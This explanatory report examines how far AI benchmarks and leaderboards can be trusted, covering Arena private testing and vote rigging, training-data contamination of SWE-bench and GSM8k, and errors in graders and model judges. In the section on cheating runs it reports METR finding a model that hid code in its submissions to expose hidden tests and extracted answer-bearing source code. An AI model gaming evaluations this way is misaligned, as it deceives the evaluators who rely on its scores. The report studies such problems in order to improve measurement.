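The paper's headline gain of 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena correctly objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test graded by a model, so the result does not show a gain in the arena itself. ArenaHard's rankings usually agree closely with the arena's, but they might not for a model trained specially on this kind of prompt.

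Singh and colleagues took the flat MMLU scores as evidence that the gain was specific to the arena. This is weak evidence, because MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and training on chats would probably not raise scores much even if it also made the model more helpful outside the arena. Chat prompts from another source would have been a better comparison.

Some of the arena's prompts also recur from month to month. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. A company that has one month's prompts therefore has some of the next month's too, although Arena's filter for very common prompts should reduce the benefit.

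### What Arena disputed and what it changed

The paper accused LMArena of having an "unstated policy" that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, when LMSYS (2024) posted them. But it also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every company could test several variants. Readers of the rules could therefore have known that companies tested models privately, but it was much less clear that a company could test many variants at once.

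It is harder to establish whether LMArena favoured anyone. The researchers found no private entries from academic laboratories and suspected that only some companies knew what they could ask for. LMArena replied that any company could submit as many variants as it had capacity for, and that Cohere had tested nine models in 2025, more than xAI or OpenAI. However, Cohere had tested none before 2025 and entered at least some of the nine for the study, and counting entries can't show who was told about the option.

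The company did change several rules, some of them more than once.

| Matter | Policy of May 2025 | Policy in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private variants | Every company may test several and gets the results privately | The same |
| Ratings that include votes from before release | "Provisional" until 2,000 new votes, if more than ten models were in testing at once | "Preliminary" until there are enough new votes, after any anonymous test |
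| Retired models | A public list | A public list |
| Data for outsiders | All votes behind the public board, from July 2025 | "A fraction of the data" |

The 2026 rule on early ratings is an improvement, because the best of ten equal variants gains about 10 points by luck and the 2025 rule would not have applied to it. The change in the last row is for the worse, because outsiders need the individual votes to recalculate the ratings.

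LMArena has not adopted the paper's two main proposals, which were to publish the score of every private variant and to limit each company to a few at a time, such as three. It defends private testing by arguing that companies test many variants anyway, and that testing them in the arena gives the public a say in which ones move forward.

### Hundreds of false votes, or two honest ones

People could also try to manipulate the votes directly. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated this on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models, to avoid disturbing the real ratings. Hundreds of dishonest votes were enough to improve a model's rank, and the defences the researchers tried did not fully solve the problem.

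A small number of votes can change the ranking because the ratings are so close together. A shift of a few points can move a model past several rivals while barely changing how often people prefer its answers. Hostile votes could presumably also push a rival down the leaderboard, which would make it look as if that model had got worse.

The simulation measured the effect of false votes that the arena had counted, but not how many false votes would be counted. In 2025, LMArena said its safeguards included bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each IP address, and a delay before publishing new ratings.

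Even when votes are honest, a model's rank can depend on very few of them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one set of Chatbot Arena data, that number was two, and removing them moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. GPT-5.1, which the researchers used as a judge, rated both votes as unlike a typical user's choice.

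Removing one loss to an equal opponent raises the rating of a model with $n$ votes by roughly $347/n$ points, or 0.07 points if it has 5,000 votes. Removing a loss to a much weaker opponent can raise it by up to twice as much. Two votes can therefore reverse the order of two models only if they are a few tenths of a point apart, and Arena's rank spread would already show them as tied. This sensitivity to a few votes is a good reason to ignore the difference between first and second place, but it doesn't make a 50-point gap less reliable. Replacing the voters with a model wouldn't help much, because neither human nor model judgments were consistently more robust in the study.

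### The companies on the board pay the company that runs it

Arena began as a university project but now earns its money from the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it introduced AI Evaluations, a service that sells AI companies and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. By June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026). That figure projects current income over a full year, but the income isn't guaranteed to recur because, as Arena's chief executive acknowledged, it depends on how much customers use the service. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

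In March TechCrunch (2026) asked the founders how they could build a neutral benchmark when the companies they rank "are also their backers". They answered "structural neutrality", a principle LMArena had earlier described as treating all models the same and letting the community's votes decide the outcome. None of the investors named in October's announcement is a leading AI laboratory, so any influence would probably come through the labs' spending as customers. Arena's current policy bars it from pausing or ending a test of a public model once it has begun, so a paying customer shouldn't be able to stop a bad score from appearing.

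These rules make it hard to buy a higher rating outright, and there is no public evidence that anyone has. Arena's financial incentives are more likely to affect which rules it chooses. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, notes that Arena's growth depends on how actively the labs test and release models, so a cap of three private variants per company would probably cost Arena money, whatever its effect on the ratings. Arena could keep selling as many tests as it likes and still address much of the concern by publishing, beside each new rating, how many private variants the company had tried.

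## What happens to a public prompt set once models have trained on it?

Once models have trained on a public prompt set, it stops being a fair way to compare them, because a higher score may only mean that a model has seen more of the answers. The set can still show that a single model has changed, but it usually becomes less sensitive to such changes. Researchers use the term "contamination" when a model's training data contains test prompts or their answers. Contamination affects arenas less because visitors keep typing new prompts. A fixed prompt set has to keep the same prompts, and the longer they stay on the public web, the more likely new models are to have learned them.

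### How test prompts get into training data

Companies train models on text gathered from much of the web. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search tool for such collections and several ways test questions get into them. Some tests use material that was already online, as SWE-bench does with bug reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People also turn tests into online quizzes or build new tests from them. Blogs and research papers quote questions as examples, and occasionally a question matches existing web text by coincidence. Most of the contaminated entries matched both the question and the answer exactly.

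Reworded copies are harder to find than exact ones. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Reasoning* that people rephrase test questions in online discussions, and that a developer may train a model on exercises that closely resemble a test and were written by another model. A company that wanted a better score could also paraphrase the questions on purpose.

Training on a test can raise a model's score on it a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a Qwen model with 7 billion weights averaged 42.5% on six tests after training on 15,000 ordinary exercises. It averaged 53.3% after training on 10,000 ordinary exercises and three copies of the tests. Training on 1.2 million ordinary exercises, without the tests, produced a still higher average of 61.2%.

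Training on similar problems is harder to judge. If it makes a model better at all problems of that kind, the higher score is accurate. The score is misleading only if the improvement doesn't carry over to new problems, and the most direct way to find out is to write some and test the model on them.

### A twin for GSM8k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built a new test to match GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They paid people to write the new set, GSM1k, without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed about the same number of steps. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and the researchers threw out any problem on which the two answers disagreed. After further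 checks, 1,205 of the 2,108 new problems remained.

The two sets had to be equally hard for the comparison to work. When 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem from a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. The new set was, if anything, slightly easier, so a model that did worse on it had probably learned something specific to the old one.

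Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, scored about the same on both sets. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, so a large gap did not mean that a model could only repeat memorized answers.

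A small gap between a model's scores on public problems and on new ones like them does not prove that the model has never seen the public ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Zhang and colleagues doubted that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. Lan and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math support this. The model had trained on GSM8k's practice problems, and it solved 95.8% of them and 96.2% of versions with new numbers and wording.

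### Other ways to look for contamination

An easier method than writing 1,205 problems by hand is to compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. A lower score on the newer tasks suggests contamination, unless those tasks are harder. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, mention a related test on which a model did better on issues from after its cutoff, possibly because they were easier. A second model with a different cutoff is a useful control, because if both models score lower on the same tasks, those tasks are probably just harder.

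Another method is to show a model part of a question and see whether it can supply the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives models the first 60% of a problem and checks whether they complete the wording and reach the right answer. Reproducing a long question exactly is strong evidence of contamination, but failing to do so is weak evidence against it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, when tested on MMLU, recalled nothing word for word but partly reconstructed many questions.

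Statistical methods of detecting memorisation also need a control. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a method that flags a question as memorised if a model becomes less likely to predict it after seeing other questions from the same set. The method flagged 45.9% of MATH, a set of competition problems, for one Qwen model. It also flagged 14.9% for Pythia-1.4B, whose training text predates MATH, so a good part of the Qwen figure may be false alarms.

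### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects and checks each fix with hidden tests. The original set, from 2023, had 2,294 tasks, many of them unclear or impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) announced a subset of 500 tasks, kept after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the originals, with three engineers reviewing each task. This subset became the standard coding test in announcements of new models.

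Brand and Denain rated SWE-bench Verified's contamination risk as high in June 2025. All of the code was public, nearly half of the tasks came from the web framework Django, and half of the bug reports dated from 2020 or earlier. They estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and gave two reasons. One was the quality of the tasks. Engineers had audited 138 tasks that the o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. These roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the full set of 500, which is more than Brand and Denain had estimated.

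OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. Contamination and bad tests make each other worse here, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that skill alone would not reliably pass.

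OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, supplied details of the bug and the fix, including line numbers. The example from GPT-5.2 is less convincing. OpenAI wrote that the model had output the exact fix, but the hint in the prompt almost revealed it. The model also put the new check a few lines too early, where it would lock out people who log in with an email address instead of a username. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model could recall.

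In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece and had experts check whether its replies contained details it had not been shown. Every model gave such details on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled part of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The larger figure probably includes some correct guesses based on general knowledge of the projects. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models named the right file for up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks, but also for up to 53% of tasks from outside SWE-bench.

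The same team then disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting the part near the bug, without changing what the programs did. Three models' scores fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points. A fourth model's score fell by 14.4 points, but the team tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the bug report made almost no difference.

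In a control test on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, the model solved 17.27% with or without the disguise. This suggests the disguise doesn't itself make a task harder, but 110 tasks are too few to be sure. If the model had lost the same proportion of its successes as it did on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer tasks.

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation in July, when its audit found about 30% of the tasks were broken. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

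The research group Epoch AI still publishes SWE-bench results but now labels the set "Flawed". According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch deletes each project's later history and blocks network access to prevent this kind of copying. In February 2026 it upgraded its harness, which raised scores significantly. It gave the upgraded version a new number and retested key models so that nobody would mistake the higher scores for progress.

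### Comparing models and tracking one

Contamination is a serious problem for rankings because it affects some models more than others. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has models rebuild programs that are already public, and measures how much of the models' code consists of 12-token sequences from the original. Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50% on 30 tasks and reached 98% on one, while eight other models never exceeded 50%. A higher score for Fable 5 on such tasks could therefore reflect better memory of existing code rather than greater skill. The problem also varies between tests. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which uses a different set of coding tasks, successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 bore little resemblance to the originals.

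Contamination is less of a problem for someone tracking one frozen snapshot. The snapshot's training is over, so contamination raises the baseline and the later score by the same amount. This no longer holds if the provider puts a newer model behind the same product name. If the newer model has learned the answers to 20 more of 500 prompts, the extra four percentage points could hide a real four-point loss.

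Even with a frozen snapshot, contamination can make a decline harder to see. Let $m$ be the share of prompts that the model answers from memory, $L_{\text{mem}}$ the loss on those prompts and $L_{\text{new}}$ the loss on the rest. The measured drop is

$$\Delta = m\,L_{\text{mem}} + (1-m)\,L_{\text{new}}$$

If 40% of the answers come from memory and whatever made the model worse leaves them all intact, $L_{\text{mem}}$ is zero, and a five-point loss on the other prompts appears as a three-point loss on the whole set. The table gives the number of paired runs needed to detect a five-point loss 80% of the time. It assumes that memorised answers always pass and that 20% of the other outcomes differ between runs.

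| Share answered from memory | Measured drop | Pairs of runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points | 630 |
| 20% | 4 points | 780 |
| 40% | 3 points | 1,050 |
| 60% | 2 points | 1,570 |
| 80% | 1 point | 3,140 |

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* similarly argues that MATH understates the improvement from a better reasoning method, because models can solve much of the set by recall.

### Do memorised answers survive?

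The table assumes that memorised answers always survive. The evidence for this is mixed, and it depends on what the provider has changed.

Quantisation makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights with fewer bits. In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) tested how this affects memorised text. He gave small Pythia models the first 32 tokens of passages they were known to have memorised and checked whether they reproduced the next 32 exactly. At 8 bits, the models still reproduced at least 97% of the passages. With the best 4-bit method, the largest model, which has a billion weights, reproduced 72% of its passages and kept about 96% of its general ability, measured by how well it predicts ordinary text. A model less than half that size reproduced 27% of its passages and kept 58% of its ability.

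If test answers behaved like these passages, a contaminated set would exaggerate the damage. Suppose that 40% of answers come from memory, and that quantisation lowers the score by ten points on those and one point on the rest. The overall score would fall by 4.6 points, although a user with new tasks would see a drop of only one. But Sasi's test counts a single wrong token as a failure, and a model may well forget the exact wording of a solution and still remember that the answer is 160. Commercial models are also far larger than the ones he tested. Sasi expects more to survive in larger models, but the shares that survived at his three sizes were 39%, 27% and 72%, which show no clear trend.

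Reduced reasoning seems to have the opposite effect. Lan and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math answer without any working. Its score on the GSM8k twins fell from 96.2% to 33.2%, a loss of 63 points. On reworded versions of problems it had trained on, it fell from 94.6% to 42.3%, a loss of 52 points. Memory therefore reduced the loss by about a sixth. If the same were true of a contaminated test in which 40% of answers came from memory, a five-point loss would show up as about 4.7 points, not 3.

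Lowering a model's effort setting is a much milder change than removing all its reasoning. *MemoReason* (2026) reports the effect of lowering it on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which answered questions about real facts and matching questions about invented ones. When the effort went from medium to low, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on the real facts and 2.25 on the invented ones. The difference between the two losses was not statistically significant, so this experiment gives no sign that familiarity protects a score. The result may not apply to memorised test answers, though, because the experiment tested knowledge of facts.

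Coding agents may be a worse case, because they need fewer steps when the code is familiar. In the experiment with disguised projects, DeepSeek-v4-Flash took an average of 46 actions per task on the original projects and 100 on the disguised ones. On one Django task, an agent reached the same fix in 37 actions on the familiar version and 217 on the disguised one. So if a provider made its agent give up sooner, a developer with private code might notice long before the change showed up in SWE-bench scores, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

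Complete survival is therefore closer to a worst case than a typical one. A tester who sees a three-point drop on an old public set can't just scale it up to five. Running new prompts as well would show how large the loss is on tasks the model has not seen.

### When a test becomes too easy

A prompt set can also saturate quickly, with models scoring so high that it no longer separates them. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the cases were unsolvable. If so, a model could score at most 76% to 85% without memorizing answers or getting lucky, and the leading models have already reached that range. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker estimates that most such tests last only months, and very good ones a year or two.

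A high score still leaves plenty of room to fall, so saturation might seem harmless to somebody looking for a decline. The trouble is that an easy prompt stays easy for a slightly weaker model. A standard way to describe this, item response theory, gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each prompt a difficulty $b$. In the simplest version, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

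The table shows how the pass rate changes on prompts of different difficulty when a model's ability falls by 0.2. The rate drops by about five percentage points on prompts that the model used to pass half the time.

| Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Drop | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 5.0 points | 1,600 |
| 80% | 76.6% | 3.4 points | 2,300 |
| 95% | 94.0% | 1.0 point | 7,600 |
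| 99% | 98.8% | 0.2 points | 36,000 |

Easy prompts are much better for detecting a fault that ruins answers regardless of difficulty, like the one that put Thai characters into Claude's English. If such a fault spoils 3% of answers, detecting it takes only about 430 runs on each side with a set that has a 99% pass rate, because an unchanged model almost never fails those prompts. With a 50% pass rate, it takes about 17,400. This is another reason to include both easy and hard prompts and score them separately.

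Prompts that a model passes about half the time give the most information about loss of ability. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that much of the useful signal in an old, contaminated test comes from the few items that are still hard and unexposed. The method in *Fluid language model benchmarking* (Hofmann, 2025) picks items to suit each model's level, which made MMLU scores less noisy. A tracker could choose its prompts the same way and then freeze them, but it would need to measure the baseline in a separate set of runs. Otherwise, the model would seem to get worse, as soon as tracking began, on prompts that were chosen because of a few lucky passes.

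### New prompts and private prompts

Testers can address both problems by regularly replacing the prompts. LiveCodeBench collects dated programming problems, and SWE-rebench adds new tasks from GitHub. These sets are good for comparing models on the same day, but scores from different dates aren't comparable because the tasks differ. With the same harness, GPT-5.4-mini passed 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% of the SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026. The model was the same, and a gap caused by different tasks can easily exceed the few points that a tracker is looking for. A tester could run the old snapshot on the new tasks, but not after a silent change has removed it.

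A private set can keep the same prompts for longer. SWE-Bench Pro draws on both public and private projects. Its designers chose the private ones because models are less likely to have trained on them, according to devtake's *OpenAI retires SWE-bench Verified*. AI Stupid Level's *Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026) explains the tracker's general method but withholds the current tasks and hidden tests. *Did They Nerf Claude?* instead uses a public set, running 50 expert-level science questions from GPQA Diamond twice a day. Anyone can check those questions, but models may have trained on them.

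Keeping prompts private also protects against special treatment by the provider. Gemini 3 Flash's response to a bare task ID shows that a model can sometimes recognise a test. A provider could likewise recognise well-known prompts and send them to a better model.

When a test's prompts are kept private, outsiders have to trust whoever holds them, which is especially awkward when the holder is the company selling the model. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives the example of GPT-5.5. OpenAI announced that it scored 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't disclose what the test contained. Ganhotra proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for private tests as well as public ones. The audit trail would cover reviews of the tasks, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner part of the set.

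A private test of a commercial model is never completely private, because every run sends the prompts to the model's provider. Zhang and colleagues believed that providers typically do not train on such requests, but they kept back a few extra GSM1k problems in case they were wrong. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025. A tracker could also publish a cryptographic hash of its private prompts on the first day. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. When the tracker retired and published the prompts, anyone could use the hash to confirm that they were the original ones.

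### Linking an old set to a new one

A tester can replace a tracker's prompts and still compare results over time by replacing only some of the prompts at once. If a tracker has 200 prompts and the tester swaps 50 every three months, any two consecutive quarters share 150 prompts, and the tester uses only those to measure the change.

| Quarters compared | Shared prompts | Earlier pass rate | Later pass rate | Change |
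|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter and spring | 150 | 62% | 60% | −2 points |
| Spring and summer | 150 | 66% | 65% | −1 point |

The model has lost about three points since winter, even though its pass rate in the table ends higher than it began. The prompts that arrived in spring were easier, which raised the level without affecting either comparison. In general, if $\delta_t$ is the change on the shared prompts at step $t$, then

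$$\text{total change} = \sum_t \delta_t \qquad SE_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sum_t SE_t^2}$$

When a tracker replaces some of its prompts every quarter, the errors in comparing scores before and after each swap accumulate. If each comparison has a standard error of 1.5 points and the errors are independent, the total after two years has a standard error of about 4.2 points. The tracker can limit this by never replacing a core of, say, 50 prompts. Scores on the core can be compared directly with those from the first day, although a smaller set of prompts gives less evidence about tasks in general.

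Two tests that share no prompts can be linked by running the same models on both. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* uses existing results to put many tests on one scale, and *BRIDGE* (2026) uses item response theory to do something similar for individual tasks. A tracker could run a few open models, whose weights never change, on its old and new prompts to measure how much harder the new ones are. This method is better for following progress over years than for detecting a small drop. Even Epoch's Capabilities Index gave Claude Opus 4.6 an interval nearly 11 points wide.

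Keeping some prompts public and others private lets outsiders repeat the public part and check the results. It also lets the tracker check for contamination after each update. If the public score rises and the private score stays level, the new model has probably learned the public answers. If both fall by a similar amount, memorization is an unlikely explanation, and the tester can look for what the provider changed.

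## Can the grader be trusted?

Every grader makes mistakes, whether it is an answer key, a program, a person or another model. An imperfect grader can still be used to track a model, because a steady error rate mostly makes real changes look smaller. A grader whose error rate changes is a bigger problem, because it can lower the score of a model that has stayed the same.

### What grading errors do to a drop

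Suppose a model gives good answers to a share $p$ of the prompts. The grader passes a share $s$ of the good answers and rejects a share $t$ of the bad ones. The tester then sees a pass rate of

$$q = s\,p + (1-t)(1-p)$$

If $p$ changes while $s$ and $t$ stay the same, the pass rate changes by

$$\Delta q = (s + t - 1)\,\Delta p$$

With $s$ at 0.95 and $t$ at 0.80, the factor is 0.75. If the model's share of good answers falls four points, from 60% to 56%, the pass rate falls only three, from 65% to 62%. The table gives the number of runs needed, with better and worse graders, to detect the same fall four times in five.

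| Good answers passed | Bad answers rejected | How a 4-point drop appears | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4 points | 2,400 |
| 95% | 80% | 3 points | 4,000 |
| 80% | 70% | 2 points | 9,500 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 points | No number is enough |

Now suppose that the model stays at 60% but the grader gets stricter with bad answers, so that $t$ rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The pass rate falls from 65% to 63%. Because the score has in fact fallen, running more prompts would make the two-point drop more statistically significant without revealing that the grader caused it.

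A tester who knows $s$ and $t$ can work back to the true share:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with $s$ and $t$ estimated from a sample of answers that people have marked. In the example, it changes 65% back to 60%. It doesn't make a drop easier to detect, though, because it enlarges the random variation by the same factor as the drop. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when $s + t - 1$ is small, and that using one set of error rates for several models assumes the grader's error rates are the same for all of them. An update to the tracked model can break that assumption even if the grader doesn't change. For example, when GPT-4 began putting backticks around its code in 2023, LeetCode's judge started failing good programs that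 it would have passed without the backticks.

### Answer keys

Errors in an answer key are the most consistent kind of grading error. A wrong entry causes right answers to fail in every run, so like a broken task it makes a drop look slightly smaller. A few wrong entries do little harm when tracking whether a model has got worse. They do more harm when comparing models, because a model that has trained on the key can earn points by repeating its mistakes.

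A key can also be right in every entry and still be a bad test, like the list of 500 primes. RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing model judges, listed the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have scored 100%. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, shuffled the order before they tried 21 judges on it. They also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

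$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. On the unshuffled list, a judge that chose the first answer 90% of the time would agree with the key 90% of the time, but the rate expected by chance would also be 90%, so its kappa would be zero. A good judge would also have a kappa of zero, so the unshuffled list could not be used to distinguish good judges from bad ones.

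### Tests that pass code people would reject

Programs that run a model's code are consistent too, but they check only what somebody wrote a test for. In March 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much the tests in SWE-bench Verified miss. Four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches that AI models had written for 95 of the 500 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers came from three of the set's 12 projects, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

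The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the tests' pass rate, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

METR's averages imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and about 33% were fit to merge. If so, the tests passed about 36% of the bad patches, which puts $t$ at roughly 0.64. The tests seldom failed a good patch. The maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. At these error rates, a four-point fall in the share of acceptable patches would lower the pass rate by about 2.5 points.

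That figure averages over every kind of bad patch. If an update made a model's code clumsier without changing what the code did, the tests would show no drop. The score can also rise while the share of patches that maintainers accept hardly changes, as happened between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them, but their code quality was poor.

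The 24-point gap is uncertain. The 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR left out of its own intervals, and the gap would be about 16 points at one end of that margin and 30 at the other. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would revise a patch after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old, so the gap for current models may be quite different.

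Grading programs can also reject good code for trivial reasons. Senior SWE-Bench, another coding test, fails a patch that is at least twice as long as the reference solution. *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, a post on Dan Luu's site, describes a task whose reference solution replaces a single line. Claude Opus 4.7's fix appeared to do the same thing but failed because it spread the new line over several. On another task, a 121-line patch passed but would have failed with one more line. A model that started laying out its code differently could lose points on this test without writing worse code.

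### Runs that may be cheating

A model can also pass a test by cheating. In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

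| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Excluding the suspect runs left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

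A tracker that runs coding tasks also has to choose how to score cheating. If it counts cheating as success, an update that makes the model cheat less will look like a decline. If it counts detected cheating as failure, the score will rise when the model gets better at hiding it. It is probably safest to keep the scoring rule and detection method fixed, save the full record of each run, and publish the number of suspect runs beside the pass rate. METR believes the wording of the instructions can also affect how much a model cheats, so the tester should keep that fixed too.

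### People

Human judgment is usually the standard for the other graders, but people disagree a good deal. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted. Some of these rejections may reflect changed standards or the lack of the automatic checks maintainers normally rely on, and they rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to acceptance. Reviewers of research papers agree even less. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports that across 36,464 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR, one reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two.

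A tester can't keep human graders the same from one test to the next. The tester may have to hire different graders in June from those who worked in March, and even the same graders may have become stricter or more tired. Mixing old and new answers in one session, with the dates removed, solves most of this problem, because any change in the graders then affects both sets.

### GPT-4 as a judge, and its successors

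A model judge either scores one answer or chooses between two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made the early case for using model judges by comparing GPT-4's choices on 80 two-part questions with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

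On the same questions in 2026, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still agreed with people about 85% of the time. Judges can hardly do much better when people disagree with each other this often. On JudgeBench, where one of the two answers is objectively correct, both models were right about 96% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4o from 2024. So judges have become much better at spotting errors, but when both answers are sound, that doesn't show which one people would prefer.

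An unchanged judge may also give a different verdict on a second reading. In an experiment reported in Luu's post, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge for Senior SWE-Bench, regraded the same patches ten times. Its verdict on whether a patch was "tasteful" differed from the official one 23% of the time. Replacing Sonnet with GPT-5.6 Sol cut the number of tasteful patches by more than half. Judges also differ when they compare ordinary chat answers. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), two judges ranked a pair of answers the same way in only 58% of cases, or 84% when neither judge gave a tie.

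Grading each answer several times and taking the majority verdict helps when a judge gives inconsistent verdicts. It does little to correct mistakes that the judge makes every time, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* for juries made of repeated samples.

### The order of the answers

Zheng and colleagues showed each judge two similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5, and then showed them again in the opposite order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and the first version of Claude in only 24%. This is a realistic test for a tracker, which also compares two answers that may come from the same model.

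Position bias in newer judges ranges from almost none to very strong. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Flash and Qwen were highly reliable, giving almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, but their bias meant those verdicts were not valid.

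Position bias depends on the material as well as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split in that study. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected Haiku's verdict on 908 pairs of summaries, and on 794 of them Haiku chose whichever summary came second. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on up to 55.6% of pairs of long answers when their order was swapped.

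*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that position bias occurs mostly when the two answers are close in quality. This is a problem for tracking a model over time, because last month's answers and this month's are usually close. If the tester always puts the old answer first and the judge favours the first position, an unchanged model will seem to get worse every month.

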